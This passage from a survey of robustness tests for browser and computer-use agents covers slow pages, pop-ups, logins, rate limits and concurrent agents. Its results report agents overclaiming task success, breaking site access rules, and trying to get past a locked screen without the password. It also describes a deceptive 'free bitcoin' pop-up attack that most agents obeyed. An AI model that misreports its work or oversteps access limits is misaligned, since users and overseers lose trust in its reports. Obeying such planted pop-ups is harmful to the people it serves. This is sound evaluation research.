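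The team's test changes only the names of the actions. One version replaces each name with a synonym, so `search` becomes `find` and `click` becomes `press`, and the other uses meaningless symbols such as `z1` and `z2`. The agent still receives a description of what every action does, and a translator like the one for the airline tasks converts each call back before it reaches the environment. The program rejects any call that uses an old name. In the shopping environment, for example, the agent gets a message that `click` is invalid and that it should use `press`.

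Gu and colleagues tested 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym, which include household chores, online shopping, databases and word games. They compared fine-tuned agents with models that had not been fine-tuned on these recordings. They also fine-tuned four models themselves, so each can be compared before and after. The table shows scores for one of the four, Google's Gemma3-12B, in three AgentGym environments. The columns for changed names average the synonym and symbol versions.

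| Environment | Original names, before fine-tuning | Original names, after | Changed names, before | Changed names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 22.5 | 46.0 | 26.0 | 22.3 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 38.7 | 84.7 | 32.7 | 53.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 16.0 | 86.5 | 13.2 | 77.4 |

With the original names, fine-tuning Gemma3-12B appears to help a lot in every environment. Once the names are changed, the fine-tuned model does slightly worse in ALFWorld than the model it started from, keeps a little under half of its gain in SciWorld, and keeps most of it in WebShop. Three of the four fine-tuned models, including Gemma3-12B, do worse in ALFWorld than their original versions under the new names.

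The largest drops were in AgentLM, a family of models that other researchers had fine-tuned on AgentBench recordings. In AgentBench's version of the shopping environment, the mid-sized AgentLM model's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. The score of GPT-3.5, which Gu and colleagues did not fine-tune, rose from 46.0 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols.

After fine-tuning, Gemma3-4B also kept calling the old action names, about 13 times per SciWorld task when the actions had synonyms and 14 times when they had symbols, compared with averages of 0.15 and 0.01 before fine-tuning. In one shopping task, a fine-tuned agent called `click`, was told to use `press`, and called `click` again.

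For a second measure, which they call Interface Reliance, Gu and colleagues gave agents both names for every action and let them choose. For $K$ tasks, where $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ count an agent's calls under each name,

$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right)$$

A value of 1 means no preference, and higher values mean a preference for the names seen in training. The logarithm keeps one long task from dominating the average. If an agent makes 20 old-name calls and no new-name calls in one task, and only one new-name call in another, the two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, while this formula gives about 3.2. The team ran every test with the names in both orders to cancel any effect of which one the prompt listed first.

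In AgentBench's household environment, the mid-sized AgentLM model scored 15.5, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5. In the shopping environment, where its success had collapsed, it scored 1.00. This doesn't fit the team's explanation well, because an agent that fails because it keeps using old names should favor them when it has the choice. However, a score of 1 could also mean that the agent made no valid calls under either name, since both counts would then be zero.

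Some agents without the fine-tuning were fragile too. GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 in the AgentBench shopping environment when symbols replaced the action names, although synonyms barely affected it. Some fine-tuned agents were unharmed, mostly in environments with few actions. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model has more chance to learn what each action means when it has many recordings and few actions. SciWorld has 26 action names in their list and the SQL environment has one, which fits that explanation. But the shopping environment where AgentLM collapsed has only two, so the number of actions can't be the whole explanation.

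Even with these exceptions, renaming gave developers information they couldn't get from the ordinary score. Gu and colleagues followed one model, Qwen3-8B, through eight rounds of training. On the database tasks, its score on the original names rose early in training, while its score on the changed names fell and only later recovered. A developer who watched only the original score could have stopped training when the agent was more brittle.

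If an agent fails after its login expires, it may have misread the error, lost track of its plan or mishandled the credentials, so the cause is hard to identify. A failure has far fewer possible causes when only a name has changed and the description still explains it.

### Telling cost from control

Gu and colleagues' work also gives some evidence that they cared about control, not only about saving effort. They could have stopped at symbols like `z1`, which take no thought to write. They also used synonyms, and several reviewers independently checked that each new name meant the same thing and made the task neither easier nor harder.

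The work was still modest. The team's published list has 98 renamed items for environments that together contain 2,024 test tasks, or about one reviewed name for every 20 tasks. A tester who wanted a second user to interfere with each task would have to design close to 2,024 separate conflicts and check an answer key for each. Careful control is practical for surface changes partly because the work doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

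The diagnostic argument applies best to agents trained on recordings of the interface they will be tested on. There is less reason to expect general-purpose models, such as the 15 that Rabanser and colleagues tested, to have memorised one airline's field names, and most of the 15 hardly reacted to the format changes. More renaming would probably reveal little about those models, so if testers keep choosing it for them, convenience or habit is a more likely reason than diagnosis.

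Rate limits are the clearest case where neither ease of implementation nor repeatability explains the choice of tests. Counting an agent's calls and refusing those above a limit takes a few more lines in a program that already sits between the agent and its tools, and the rule is as repeatable as a renaming. A realistic limit would also need a clock, but even a simple count would penalise an agent for sending too many requests. Three of the eight suites in the coverage count inject rate-limit errors, but none of them counts requests. It is unclear from their papers whether the designers considered a counter and rejected it or treated a rate limit as one more error code on a list.

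## What does it take to reproduce slow pages, pop-ups and logins?

When an agent clicks "Confirm" on a booking site, a script in the page picks up the click and sends a request over the network to the airline's server, which checks the login and changes the booking. Slow pages, pop-ups and expired logins disrupt different steps in this process, so testers need different tools to reproduce them.

### Four places to intervene

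*PrimBench*, the documentation for a benchmark whose code is called WebStress, sorts these tools into four layers. The benchmark has seven working website replicas, including an email service, a shop and a travel site, with 519 tasks and 530 altered versions of them.

| Layer | When it acts | What it can produce | What it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | once, before the first page loads | phishing emails, look-alike products | delays, or any change during the run |
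| Server | once, after the data is in place | shuffled lists, scrambled dates, a missing label | any change during the run |
| Network | on each matching request | real delays and error codes, an expired session | a window that covers part of the page |
| Browser | on each click or keystroke | pop-ups, clicks with no effect, mislabelled buttons | real network timing |

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes the BreakingWeb benchmark, which has the same four layers and appears to come from the same project. It explains that the layers are kept separate because an error simulated inside the page lacks the timing of a real network failure, and a component that only handles network traffic cannot hide part of a page.

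One PrimBench example shows how the layers work together when an agent has to star an email. Each click on the star sends a request, and the network layer returns a temporary server error for the first two. An agent that notices the missing star and keeps trying will succeed on the third attempt. An agent that clicks once and reports "Done" scores zero, because the grader checks the email's record on the server, not the screen or the agent's report.

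The benchmark's design rules require that an attentive agent be able to notice every problem and get past it with a limited number of extra actions. This requirement suits slow pages and pop-ups better than logins, where an agent may have to stop and wait for its user.

### Slow pages

A browser usually receives a page's text and basic layout first, then fetches the scripts, images and styles that the page refers to. Until the scripts load, the page can look finished although some of its buttons do nothing. Content that loads late can also move other parts of the page. If an advert loads above a form, the form slides down, and a click aimed at "Confirm" may land on something else. Agents are probably more prone to such misclicks than people, because an agent often chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the page can change while the model is still computing its next action.

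With a one-shot imitation of a slow page, such as a timeout message, the agent never sees a half-loaded page, so it doesn't have to judge whether the page is broken or just slow. It also can't make matters worse by clicking again, whereas on a real site a second click can place a second order. PrimBench includes a perturbation for this, in which two quick clicks on a submit button carry out the action twice.

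To reproduce slow loading faithfully, testers have to hold back parts of a real page. Kara and colleagues do this with WAREX, the proxy described earlier. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the agent's browser and another to the website, and it reads and edits what passes between them. Testers install the proxy's certificate on the test machine so that the browser accepts it. They can choose which addresses to disturb and when, for example only the third time the agent opens a page. The proxy lengthened runs by only about 10%.

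The team ran agents based on GPT-4o on three existing benchmarks. WebArena runs copies of sites such as a forum and a shop's back office on the tester's machine, REAL offers online replicas of commercial sites, and WebVoyager uses live websites. The table gives the share of tasks the agents completed. In the rows marked "told to refresh", the agent's instructions included a short passage about reloading the page after a temporary error.

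| Condition | WebArena (660 tasks) | REAL (112 tasks) | WebVoyager (643 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

The network-error condition combines a ten-second delay with an error page, so it tests whether the agent tries again, more than whether it can handle a slow page. On WebArena, agents often gave up, taking 3.2 steps on average compared with 12.6 without the fault. On WebVoyager the extra instruction recovered nearly all of the loss, so the agent was able to cope but didn't do so unprompted. On REAL it had no clear effect, since 4.5% and 3.6% of 112 tasks are five tasks and four. (The paper's text puts the gain from the instruction after server errors on WebVoyager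 at 0.25%, which doesn't match the rise from 30% to 41% in its own table.)

Kara and colleagues also delayed scripts by ten seconds, which is much closer to what a slow page does. The effect depended on the website. WebVoyager's live sites load many scripts, and delaying five requests per task left success about the same or 2% higher. The replicas in WebArena and REAL load few scripts, so each delay disabled more of the page. Most testers use replicas because they are repeatable, but script delays may do more harm on a replica than on the real site.

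The software that operates the browser also seemed to matter. Agents that used Playwright did noticeably worse once scripts were more than five seconds late, while the agent that used Selenium coped with delays of up to 30 seconds. But only the Selenium agent ran on live websites, so the experiment can't show whether the software or the sites caused the difference. A tester who picks a ten-second delay may be measuring the agent's browser software as much as its language model.

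On REAL, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times, Qwen2.5-VL 37 times, and GPT-OSS, a smaller model that received no screenshots, 15 times. GPT-OSS's lower count makes sense because broken buttons and missing images are easier to notice in a screenshot than in text.

StressWeb, by Bai and colleagues, has no slow-page setting, but one of its six altered environments produces a similar symptom by giving each click or text submission a 35% chance of doing nothing. Across eight models, the share of checkpoints (milestones within a task, such as reaching the right page) that agents passed fell from 54.3% on clean sites to 46.1%. Unlike on a slow page, clicking again at once helps in this environment and waiting does not. Agents repeated an action immediately in 83.2% of the runs, up from 58.4% on the clean sites, and some of those repeats were the right response. On a page that is still loading, the same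 habit could submit a form twice.

PrimBench has more realistic timing. Its delays can occur once, come and go, grow over the run, cluster in slow periods, affect only requests that save something, or follow a distribution in which most replies are quick and a few are very slow. A separate perturbation shows a loading placeholder that stays until the agent refreshes the page or navigates elsewhere.

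None of these suites seems to include the moving button. None of the 29 perturbation families listed in PrimBench moves an element after the agent has looked at it, and StressWeb's shifted layouts appear to be in place when the page loads. To reproduce a moving button, the tester has to change the page between the agent's screenshot and its click. A fixed timer would move the button before a slow model clicks but after a fast one does, so the change has to be timed from the agent's screenshot. A proxy that handles only network traffic can't detect when the screenshot is taken, and connecting it to the agent's code would give up a proxy's main advantage, which is that the same test works with any agent.

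### Ordinary pop-ups

Most web pop-ups today are part of the page, drawn over the other content and often set to block clicks on it. When they appear depends on what the visitor has done. A cookie notice appears on the first visit, a newsletter offer perhaps on the third page, and a survey after a purchase. Closing a pop-up usually leaves a record in the browser, so the same one doesn't return. A test that starts every task in a fresh browser will therefore show the first-visit notice every time and never the messages meant for returning customers.

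Researchers can imitate a pop-up without creating a window. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of disturbance to the 369 virtual desktop tasks in OSWorld, giving 3,321 test cases. Five affect what the agent sees (pop-ups, a lower screen resolution, scattered marks, subtitles and overlapping applications). Two are unexpected operations, a stray click and a shortcut that minimises every window. The other two, a network failure and a locked screen, are in place before the task starts.

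The pop-up exists only in the screenshot. The test program draws a box, by default a quarter the size of the screen, with an OK button and an invitation to install a browser extension by clicking at certain coordinates. If the agent clicks OK, the click lands on whatever is really at that point on the desktop, and the published procedure has no step that removes the box afterwards. Sun and colleagues' example of a failure is an agent that clicked the pop-up although the button it needed was visible. Ignoring the box is the best response because it can't block anything, but the agent would have to click a real window that blocked the page. The test could therefore penalise a habit that works on most websites.

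The default wording also comes from earlier research on pop-up attacks on agents, though the benchmark's stated purpose is to test non-hostile disturbances. Sun and colleagues offer other wordings, including one announcing that a gift is waiting.

| Agent | Undisturbed | Pop-ups | Network failure | Locked screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 10.3% | 22.0% | 10.5% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 15.5% | 19.8% | 9.4% |
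| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.5% |

These success rates are so low that the drops are hard to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 16 of the 369 tasks without disruptions and about five with pop-ups. Current models are far stronger, so these results are weak evidence about them. The network failure had only a mild effect on the UI-TARS agents, probably because many of the tasks, such as editing a document or an image, don't need the internet.

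More realistic pop-ups take only a little more work. PrimBench inserts a cookie notice, newsletter offer or survey into the page after a set number of navigations. The agent can close it with a deliberately small button or by pressing Escape. To make the pop-up depend on earlier visits as well as the current session, a tester could start some runs with a saved browser profile in which the user has already dismissed the notice.

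Bai and colleagues built pop-ups into their generated websites. They wrote the 149 tasks first, then had the sites generated with all the pages and functions those tasks need, so every task could be completed. People then checked the sites and made small repairs.

With pop-ups, the average share of checkpoints the agents passed fell from 54.3% to 43.0%. (Averaging the figures in the paper's table gives 53.9% rather than 54.3% for the clean sites.) The agents also needed about 73 steps per task, up from 62. Computer science graduate students completed every task under both conditions, taking 7.0 steps on the clean sites and 9.7 with pop-ups, good evidence that the tasks were still solvable.

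Bai and colleagues also compared the number of tasks each agent claimed to have finished with the number it had finished. Agents overclaimed even on the clean sites, and more so on the altered ones. In the worst case, they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. This figure comes from sites where the team had changed single clicks to double clicks, so it doesn't measure the effect of pop-ups. Overclaiming still matters for slow pages, pop-ups and logins, because a user who believes the agent's report won't check whether the booking went through.

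Kara and colleagues, by contrast, report that agents typically handle pop-ups with a close button correctly, though they give no figures. The pop-ups probably differed, since those in StressWeb vary in their prompts and in what the agent must do to get past them. If so, "handles pop-ups" is too broad a description of an agent, and testers need to report what kind of pop-up they used.

### A deceptive pop-up is a different test

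Kara and colleagues publish detailed numbers for only one kind of pop-up, an attack. The window promises free bitcoin to anyone who clicks ACCEPT, and its large green button leads to another website. They showed it to three models on the 112 REAL tasks.

| Model | Clicked the button | Reported the task infeasible at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 109 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS | 110 | 2 |

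The two columns add up to 112 for every model, so apparently no agent closed the window and went on with its task. The team preferred agents to report the task as infeasible immediately. An agent that meets an ordinary cookie notice should instead deal with it and carry on, and would fail if it gave up.

After the click, many agents eventually noticed something was wrong. In 88 runs, GPT-4o later reported that the task was infeasible, and some agents tried to navigate away from the fake site. Others carried on with their original task there, including one that searched the prank site for a laptop.

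The result is evidence that these models trusted a fraudulent message, which is a security problem, but it is almost no evidence of how often agents fail because a newsletter offer is in the way. A table of robustness scores that listed the 97% click rate under "pop-ups" would greatly exaggerate the problem with ordinary ones, and a developer who trained agents to abandon any page with an unexpected window would make them worse at everyday browsing.

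### Logins

After a visitor signs in, the server gives the browser a token, which the browser sends with every later request. The server may stop accepting the token after a fixed time or a period of inactivity. The visitor usually finds out at the next request, when the site returns an error or a sign-in page, and may lose a half-completed form. Signing in again may require a second factor, such as a code sent to the account holder's phone. If the account belongs to the user, the agent has to ask the user for the code and wait.

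A single rejected request, as in the suite by Zhou and colleagues, reproduces none of this. The locked screen in AgentHijack reproduces some of it, because the lock stays until somebody enters a password. But Sun and colleagues lock the computer before the task begins, so no session expires partway through and the agent has no work to lose.

The agents also may not have faced the same task. The prompt that Sun and colleagues print for general-purpose models includes the computer's password, but their prompt for the UI-TARS agents doesn't. Locking the screen hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate, but it cut that of UI-TARS-1.5-7B by more than half. The team describes UI-TARS as trying to get past the lock screen without knowing the password. An agent in that position should report the problem, so a lower success rate doesn't show that it is less robust.

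The team's own agent did better, at 20.2%, because a second model inspects the screen before the task starts and reports any problem it finds. In the paper's examples, the agent then works in a repaired environment. Reporting a locked screen is good behaviour, but after the repair the agent no longer faces the condition the test was supposed to impose.

In PrimBench, a session expires after a set number of requests. The site then rejects every request until the browser requests the sign-in address. This reproduction is stateful, and none of the eight suites counted earlier has a stateful reproduction of logins.

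Expiring a session after a set number of requests instead of minutes saves machine time, since waiting for a half-hour session to run out in each of the 519 tasks would take about 260 hours. But it changes which agents are likely to be logged out. An agent that finishes its task in a few requests never reaches the expiry, while in a real session the agent most at risk is a slow one that spends a long time thinking. PrimBench also doesn't mention a password check or a second factor as part of this rule.

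A complete reproduction of an expired login would use all four layers. The starting data would include an account with a known password, the server would record each session and when it ends, the network would carry the server's rejections, and the browser would show a sign-in form and lose the unsaved text. A tester who owns the website can build all of this with ordinary web development, including a simulated phone that receives codes, but it takes much longer than adding a delay.

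#### Access barriers that don't go away

*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when they can't get in at all. Its benchmark has nine families of access barriers. One covers login walls, second factors and expired sessions, and others include dead links, paywalls, regional restrictions and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors). The barriers last for the whole run, so retrying doesn't help. The agent has to find the same information from a legitimate source or explain to the user why it can't.

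The sandbox part of the benchmark has 225 requests, 25 for each family, on 161 invented websites. Each request has three variants. In the first, the page is open. In the second, it is blocked but a legitimate copy or another version exists elsewhere. In the third, no acceptable alternative exists. An agent that always answers will fail the third variant, and one that always gives up will fail the second. Every copy, alternative version and look-alike page contains a distinct value, so the grader can identify the agent's source from its answer.

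The rules allow an agent to sign in with credentials the user has supplied, but not with credentials it finds elsewhere. It must also obey each site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. The agents had to infer these rules from the sites, as they would in practice. If only the user can unlock a page, asking the user for help counts as success.

| Model (sandbox results) | Success, page open | Success, page blocked | Honest reports when no alternative exists | Runs that broke an access rule |
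|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.6% | 55.8% | 78.2% | 7.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9% | 56.9% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.9% | 57.8% | 68.4% | 11.0% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 99.1% | 27.1% | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| Average of 13 models | 89.4% | 43.7% | 58.0% | 11.0% |

MiniMax's model had the highest success rate of the 13 models when pages were open and the second lowest when they were blocked. But half of the blocked tasks have no solution, so an agent that always stopped and correctly explained the problem would score 50%, more than the average model. Claude Haiku 5.5 did well on blocked pages mostly because it was careful. It found the information in only 27.6% of cases where a legitimate source existed.

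Instructions also helped on blocked pages. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek's model the access rules and a checklist for its final report, its success rate rose from 57.8% to 70.7%.

These averages cover all nine families, so they don't measure how agents cope with logins in particular. The benchmark also tests a different skill from the one needed in the flight-booking example. Most of its tasks involve finding information, which may be available elsewhere, whereas an agent that has a seat on hold must get back into the same account and check the booking's status.

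#### Real accounts and site rules

Liu and colleagues also built a second set of 180 tasks from real barriers on 121 live websites. They captured each target page in October 2026, and the test program replays the recordings under the original addresses, so the 13 models could make any number of requests without contacting the sites. The average success rate was 63.4%. This can't be compared directly with the 89.4% from the sandbox because the second set has no versions with the barrier removed.

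The recordings work well for pages that stay inaccessible, but they can't reproduce a successful login because they contain only the replies that the testers captured, and a server's response to a new sign-in depends on the account, the code and the time. For logins, the team used restricted AI models and datasets that require credentials, so the agent is blocked as soon as it tries to open them.

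Testing on the live sites would avoid this problem but create others. The testers would need accounts, and purchases, messages and saved settings would carry over from one run to the next unless someone reset them. Many sites' terms of service also restrict automated access, and an operator who notices repeated scripted sign-ins may suspend the accounts. Agents broke an access rule in 17.7% of runs on the recorded sites, compared with 11.0% in the sandbox, and the testers would be answerable for such violations on a live site. Kara and colleagues intend their proxy for controlled test environments, not arbitrary production systems.

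Some benchmark designers avoid such sites. According to Liu and colleagues, a recent benchmark called CAP filtered out websites with access barriers to make sure its tasks were solvable. In this case, the solvability requirement discussed in the previous section removed from the test a condition that agents face in real use.

### What has become cheap

Pop-ups are now easy to test, because a proxy or a few lines of code in the page can add one to any site. Drawing a pop-up on a screenshot still takes less work than adding a real one, but the difference is so small that saving effort is no longer a good reason to draw it.

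Some kinds of slowness are easy to reproduce. A ten-second delay once per task would add under two hours to a run of WebArena's 660 tasks, which takes about 29 hours at the average speed Kara and colleagues measured. Late scripts are as easy to produce as late pages. Choosing a realistic delay is harder, because the effect varies with the website and possibly the browser software. Making a button move at the wrong moment also requires a test program that follows the agent's timing.

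Logins have become easy to reproduce only in their simplest form, a login that expires on a website the tester controls. Adding second factors and saved work takes more development time, though testers could start from PrimBench's replicas. Most tests still can't reproduce sign-in systems run by other companies, because reproducing how those systems treat an automated visitor takes the operator's permission as well as programming. Leaving these systems out is weaker evidence of convenience bias, because a team with plenty of time and money might leave them out too.

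## What does it take to reproduce rate limits and simultaneous users?

Reproducing a rate limit takes only a counter and a clock, but the three suites that inject rate-limit errors don't count the agent's requests. The agent should respond differently to an injected error than to a real limit.

### Why a random error is not a rate limit

If a test makes each call fail independently with probability 0.2, a call and its three retries will all fail 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time, however quickly the agent retries.

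Suppose a server accepts 10 calls in each minute and the agent makes one every two seconds. The calls at seconds 0 to 18 use up the quota, and the server refuses every call from second 20 until second 60. The table shows what happens when the agent retries after waiting 1, 2 and 4 seconds.

| Attempt | Second | Chance that every try so far has failed (random errors) | Fixed quota |
|---|---|---|---|
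| First call | 20 | 20% | refused |
| First retry | 21 | 4% | refused |
| Second retry | 23 | 0.8% | refused |
| Third retry | 27 | 0.16% | refused |

If the agent keeps doubling its waits, it tries again at seconds 35, 51 and 83, and only the last call succeeds. Many servers send a waiting time with the refusal, and an agent that reads it would wait 40 seconds and succeed at second 60. An agent that makes one call every six seconds never hits the limit.

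Raising the rate of random errors doesn't make them behave like a quota. The quota refuses 20 of the agent's 30 calls in a minute. If random errors hit two-thirds of calls, four tries in a row would all fail only about 20% of the time, so the best response would still be to retry at once, which only wastes calls under the quota. A test with random errors can therefore reward the agent that would do worst against a real limit.

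The exact rule also matters. Some servers count calls over the last 60 seconds instead of the current minute, and some count refused calls too. If a server does both, an agent that keeps calling every two seconds stays blocked until it stops for most of a minute.

The clock takes more thought than the counter. With a real clock, fast agents reach the limit more often than slow ones. A simulated clock that advances by a fixed amount with each call removes this difference, but then the agent needs a tool for waiting. None of the 20 tools Gupta lists for ReliabilityBench lets the agent wait, so an agent that hits a rate limit there can only call again, do something else or give up.

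Testers can also use live services. The MCP-Atlas benchmark runs its tasks on production tool servers that return real rate limits, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026). However, testers can't set these limits or make them occur at the same point in every run.

A provider may also limit the agent's calls to the language model it runs on. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault-injection tool that can imitate this, but again as a single error.

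### What ReliabilityBench found about rate limits

Gupta ran 1,280 episodes, each a single attempt at one task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, made 480 attempts each. The other 320 were an ablation that tested each fault type separately, with 80 runs per type, to see which did the most harm. Gupta used the medium fault profile, in which 17.5% of calls receive a fault.

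| Faults injected | Successful runs out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
| Partial replies only | 78 | 97.50% |
| A mixture | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that agents struggle with backoff (waiting longer between tries) and retry logic when they meet rate limits. But the best and worst results differ by only four runs. If rate limits and timeouts were equally harmful, a split at least this uneven would still turn up about one time in five. The ablation also had no fault-free group, so it can't show how much harm rate limits do.

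Backoff couldn't have helped the agents, because the injector makes a new random draw for every call. In Gupta's pseudocode, a timeout and a temporary rate limit both return an error message in place of the tool's reply, and only the wording differs. Gupta observed that agents tended to abandon the task after a rate-limit error instead of retrying. If the gap is real, the models probably took "too many requests" as a reason to stop.

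In a test that counts requests against a quota, every extra call an agent makes to recover from a fault would also bring it closer to its next refusal. Gupta compared ReAct, in which the agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools, with Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reflects on its failures. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and made 1.2 extra calls per fault, while Reflexion agents recovered from 35 of 52 and made 1.8.

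Gupta tested only two models and ran each configuration twice, and suggests that production-scale evaluation may need more than 10,000 episodes to measure rare failures precisely.

### Where the error message appears

Woo and colleagues found that an agent's response to an error depends on where the error appears in the conversation. They tested 13 open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, when a temporary error appeared only in the tool's reply, five of the six original models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When they removed the failed call and described the error in the user's message instead, the same five models almost always responded correctly.

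This form of delivery caused a different problem in Llama models, which often failed to stop when they should have. After errors that no retry could fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary tool reply, but in only 2% when the failed call was missing from the conversation. Keeping the failed call and adding a new user message after it raised the rate to 100%.

Anyone who injects an error has to choose how it will appear to the agent, and they usually keep the test software's default. A robustness score for rate limits therefore depends partly on the format of the error message. Two test suites could inject the same fault at the same rate and still rank the same models differently.

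Woo and colleagues also classify a rate limit as a temporary error and count an immediate repeat of the call as the correct response. They give the agent a hint that "retrying the same call is expected to succeed". In the quota example, this advice is wrong for 40 seconds. They also warn of a more serious danger, that a timeout doesn't prove that an action failed. Their experiments used read-only tools and benchmark tasks and did not measure side effects. They advise limiting the hint to calls that are safe to repeat.

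### When the action succeeds but the reply is lost

Suppose an agent sends a request to confirm a booking. The airline's server makes the booking, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent sees the same timeout it would see if the request had never reached the server. The customer may end up with two bookings if the agent retries, or with none if it assumes the booking went through.

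Retrying is harmless if the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a passenger's meal to vegetarian is idempotent, but adding a suitcase isn't. Engineers can make other actions safe to repeat by giving each request a unique identifier, so the server can recognise a repeat and doesn't act on it again.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a small system with three operations, with and without this protection. In one set of trials, each action took effect but its reply was lost or delayed. Three simpler set-ups had no protection against repeats. The full set-up gave each action a stable identity, kept a lasting record of it and, after a failure, checked with the target system to find out what had happened.

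| Operation | Trials | Repeated actions, each simpler set-up | Repeated actions, full set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an alert | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Create or update a ticket | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Move a case to its next stage, if it is still in the expected one | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 0 |

The overall rate of 66% depends on the mix of operations in the test. The simpler set-ups repeated every alert and ticket action, but the rule about the expected stage blocked every repeat of a case move. With only alerts and tickets, the rate would have been 100%.

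The ticket rows also show that a grader comparing only the final state of the database can miss repeated operations. Updating a ticket twice can leave the same final value as updating it once, but Xu counts it as a repeat because the target system recorded two operations. Missing the repeat may be reasonable for a ticket, but not if each update also sends the customer an email.

Xu also tested a version that kept the identifiers and the record but never checked with the target system after a failure. It repeated no actions, but in every observed trial it couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect. In the booking example, the customer wouldn't pay twice, but the agent couldn't tell them whether they had a seat. The full set-up resolved every such case but ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one.

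Xu's preprint tests the software around an agent, not the agent's judgement. Xu collected 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases beforehand and replayed them, so no model had to decide whether to retry. The experiment shows that lost replies produce duplicates when nothing prevents them, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would check the booking before retrying.

Testing that judgement in a simulated environment would take little code. Gupta's injector simulates a timeout by returning an error message without running the tool, so a retry can't duplicate anything. (For faults such as schema drift, it runs the tool and alters the reply, so a repeated call could take effect twice.) For timeouts, a tester could run the tool before returning the error message. Grading would be harder. Gupta's check for travel tasks looks up the reservation by flight number, so it could miss a second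 booking of the same flight. The tester would need to count bookings as well as check that the right one exists.

### Two agents and one seat

Whether an agent hits a rate limit can also depend on other users, because a quota often belongs to an account. Two agents that each make a call every eight seconds would stay under the limit of 10 calls a minute if they worked alone. If they share an account, the server starts refusing their calls after 40 seconds.

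Shared records cause less visible failures. In this example, two agents serve different customers, and the flight has one seat left.

| Second | Agent A | Agent B | Seats shown in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reads "1 seat left" | | 1 |
| 5 | | reads "1 seat left" | 1 |
| 20 | books, sets the count to 0 | | 0 |
| 25 | | books, sets the count to 0 | 0 |

Two customers now have the same seat, and the record looks normal. Each agent acted correctly given what it had read. A well-designed booking system checks the count again before booking and refuses agent B, but many shared documents and files have no such check.

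Database engineers have studied these problems for decades. A stale read is a decision based on a value that has since changed, and a lost update occurs when one writer overwrites another's change without seeing it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are concurrency problems like these. Agents are especially prone to them because a language model may take seconds or minutes between reading a record and changing it, while an ordinary program takes milliseconds.

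A simple model shows how much the delay matters. If other users change a record at random at an average rate $r$, and an agent takes time $d$ between reading and writing it, the chance that someone changes it in between is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rd}$$

For a record that changes once an hour on average, a program that takes 0.05 seconds has a 0.0014% chance of a collision. An agent that takes 30 seconds has a 0.83% chance, about 600 times as high. Even so, 1,000 ordinary test runs of the agent would produce only about eight collisions. Testers therefore have to cause collisions on purpose, and the resulting failure rates are a poor guide to how often collisions happen in practice.

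Causing them reliably is also difficult, because the order of events can change from run to run. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single message between agents by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. On average the runs took 59 seconds longer, but the median increase was under 7 seconds. A few very long runs probably account for most of the average increase, and some of it may be ordinary variation between runs.

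Several outcomes may also be correct. Either customer can have the last seat, as long as the other learns that it is gone. With two agents, a grader has to accept the result of either one acting first, and with four agents there can be up to 24 possible orders.

### What researchers have measured when agents collide

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. A run is correct if its result matches what the agents would have produced by working one at a time, in some order. The paper demonstrates the problem on a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's software. Agent A has to find and repair every service running a faulty version. Agent B has to create a trial copy of one service, which will later receive a small share of real traffic.

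Agent A lists the services before the trial copy exists. Agent B then reads the service's version before A has repaired it, so B copies the faulty version. Both agents report success, but the faulty copy stays in place. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have been correct.

The failure depends on the agent's judgement as well as on timing, so it is a reasonable subject for a robustness test. A's last check listed the new copy, but A decided that it was outside its task. A more cautious agent could have questioned it, although Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently.

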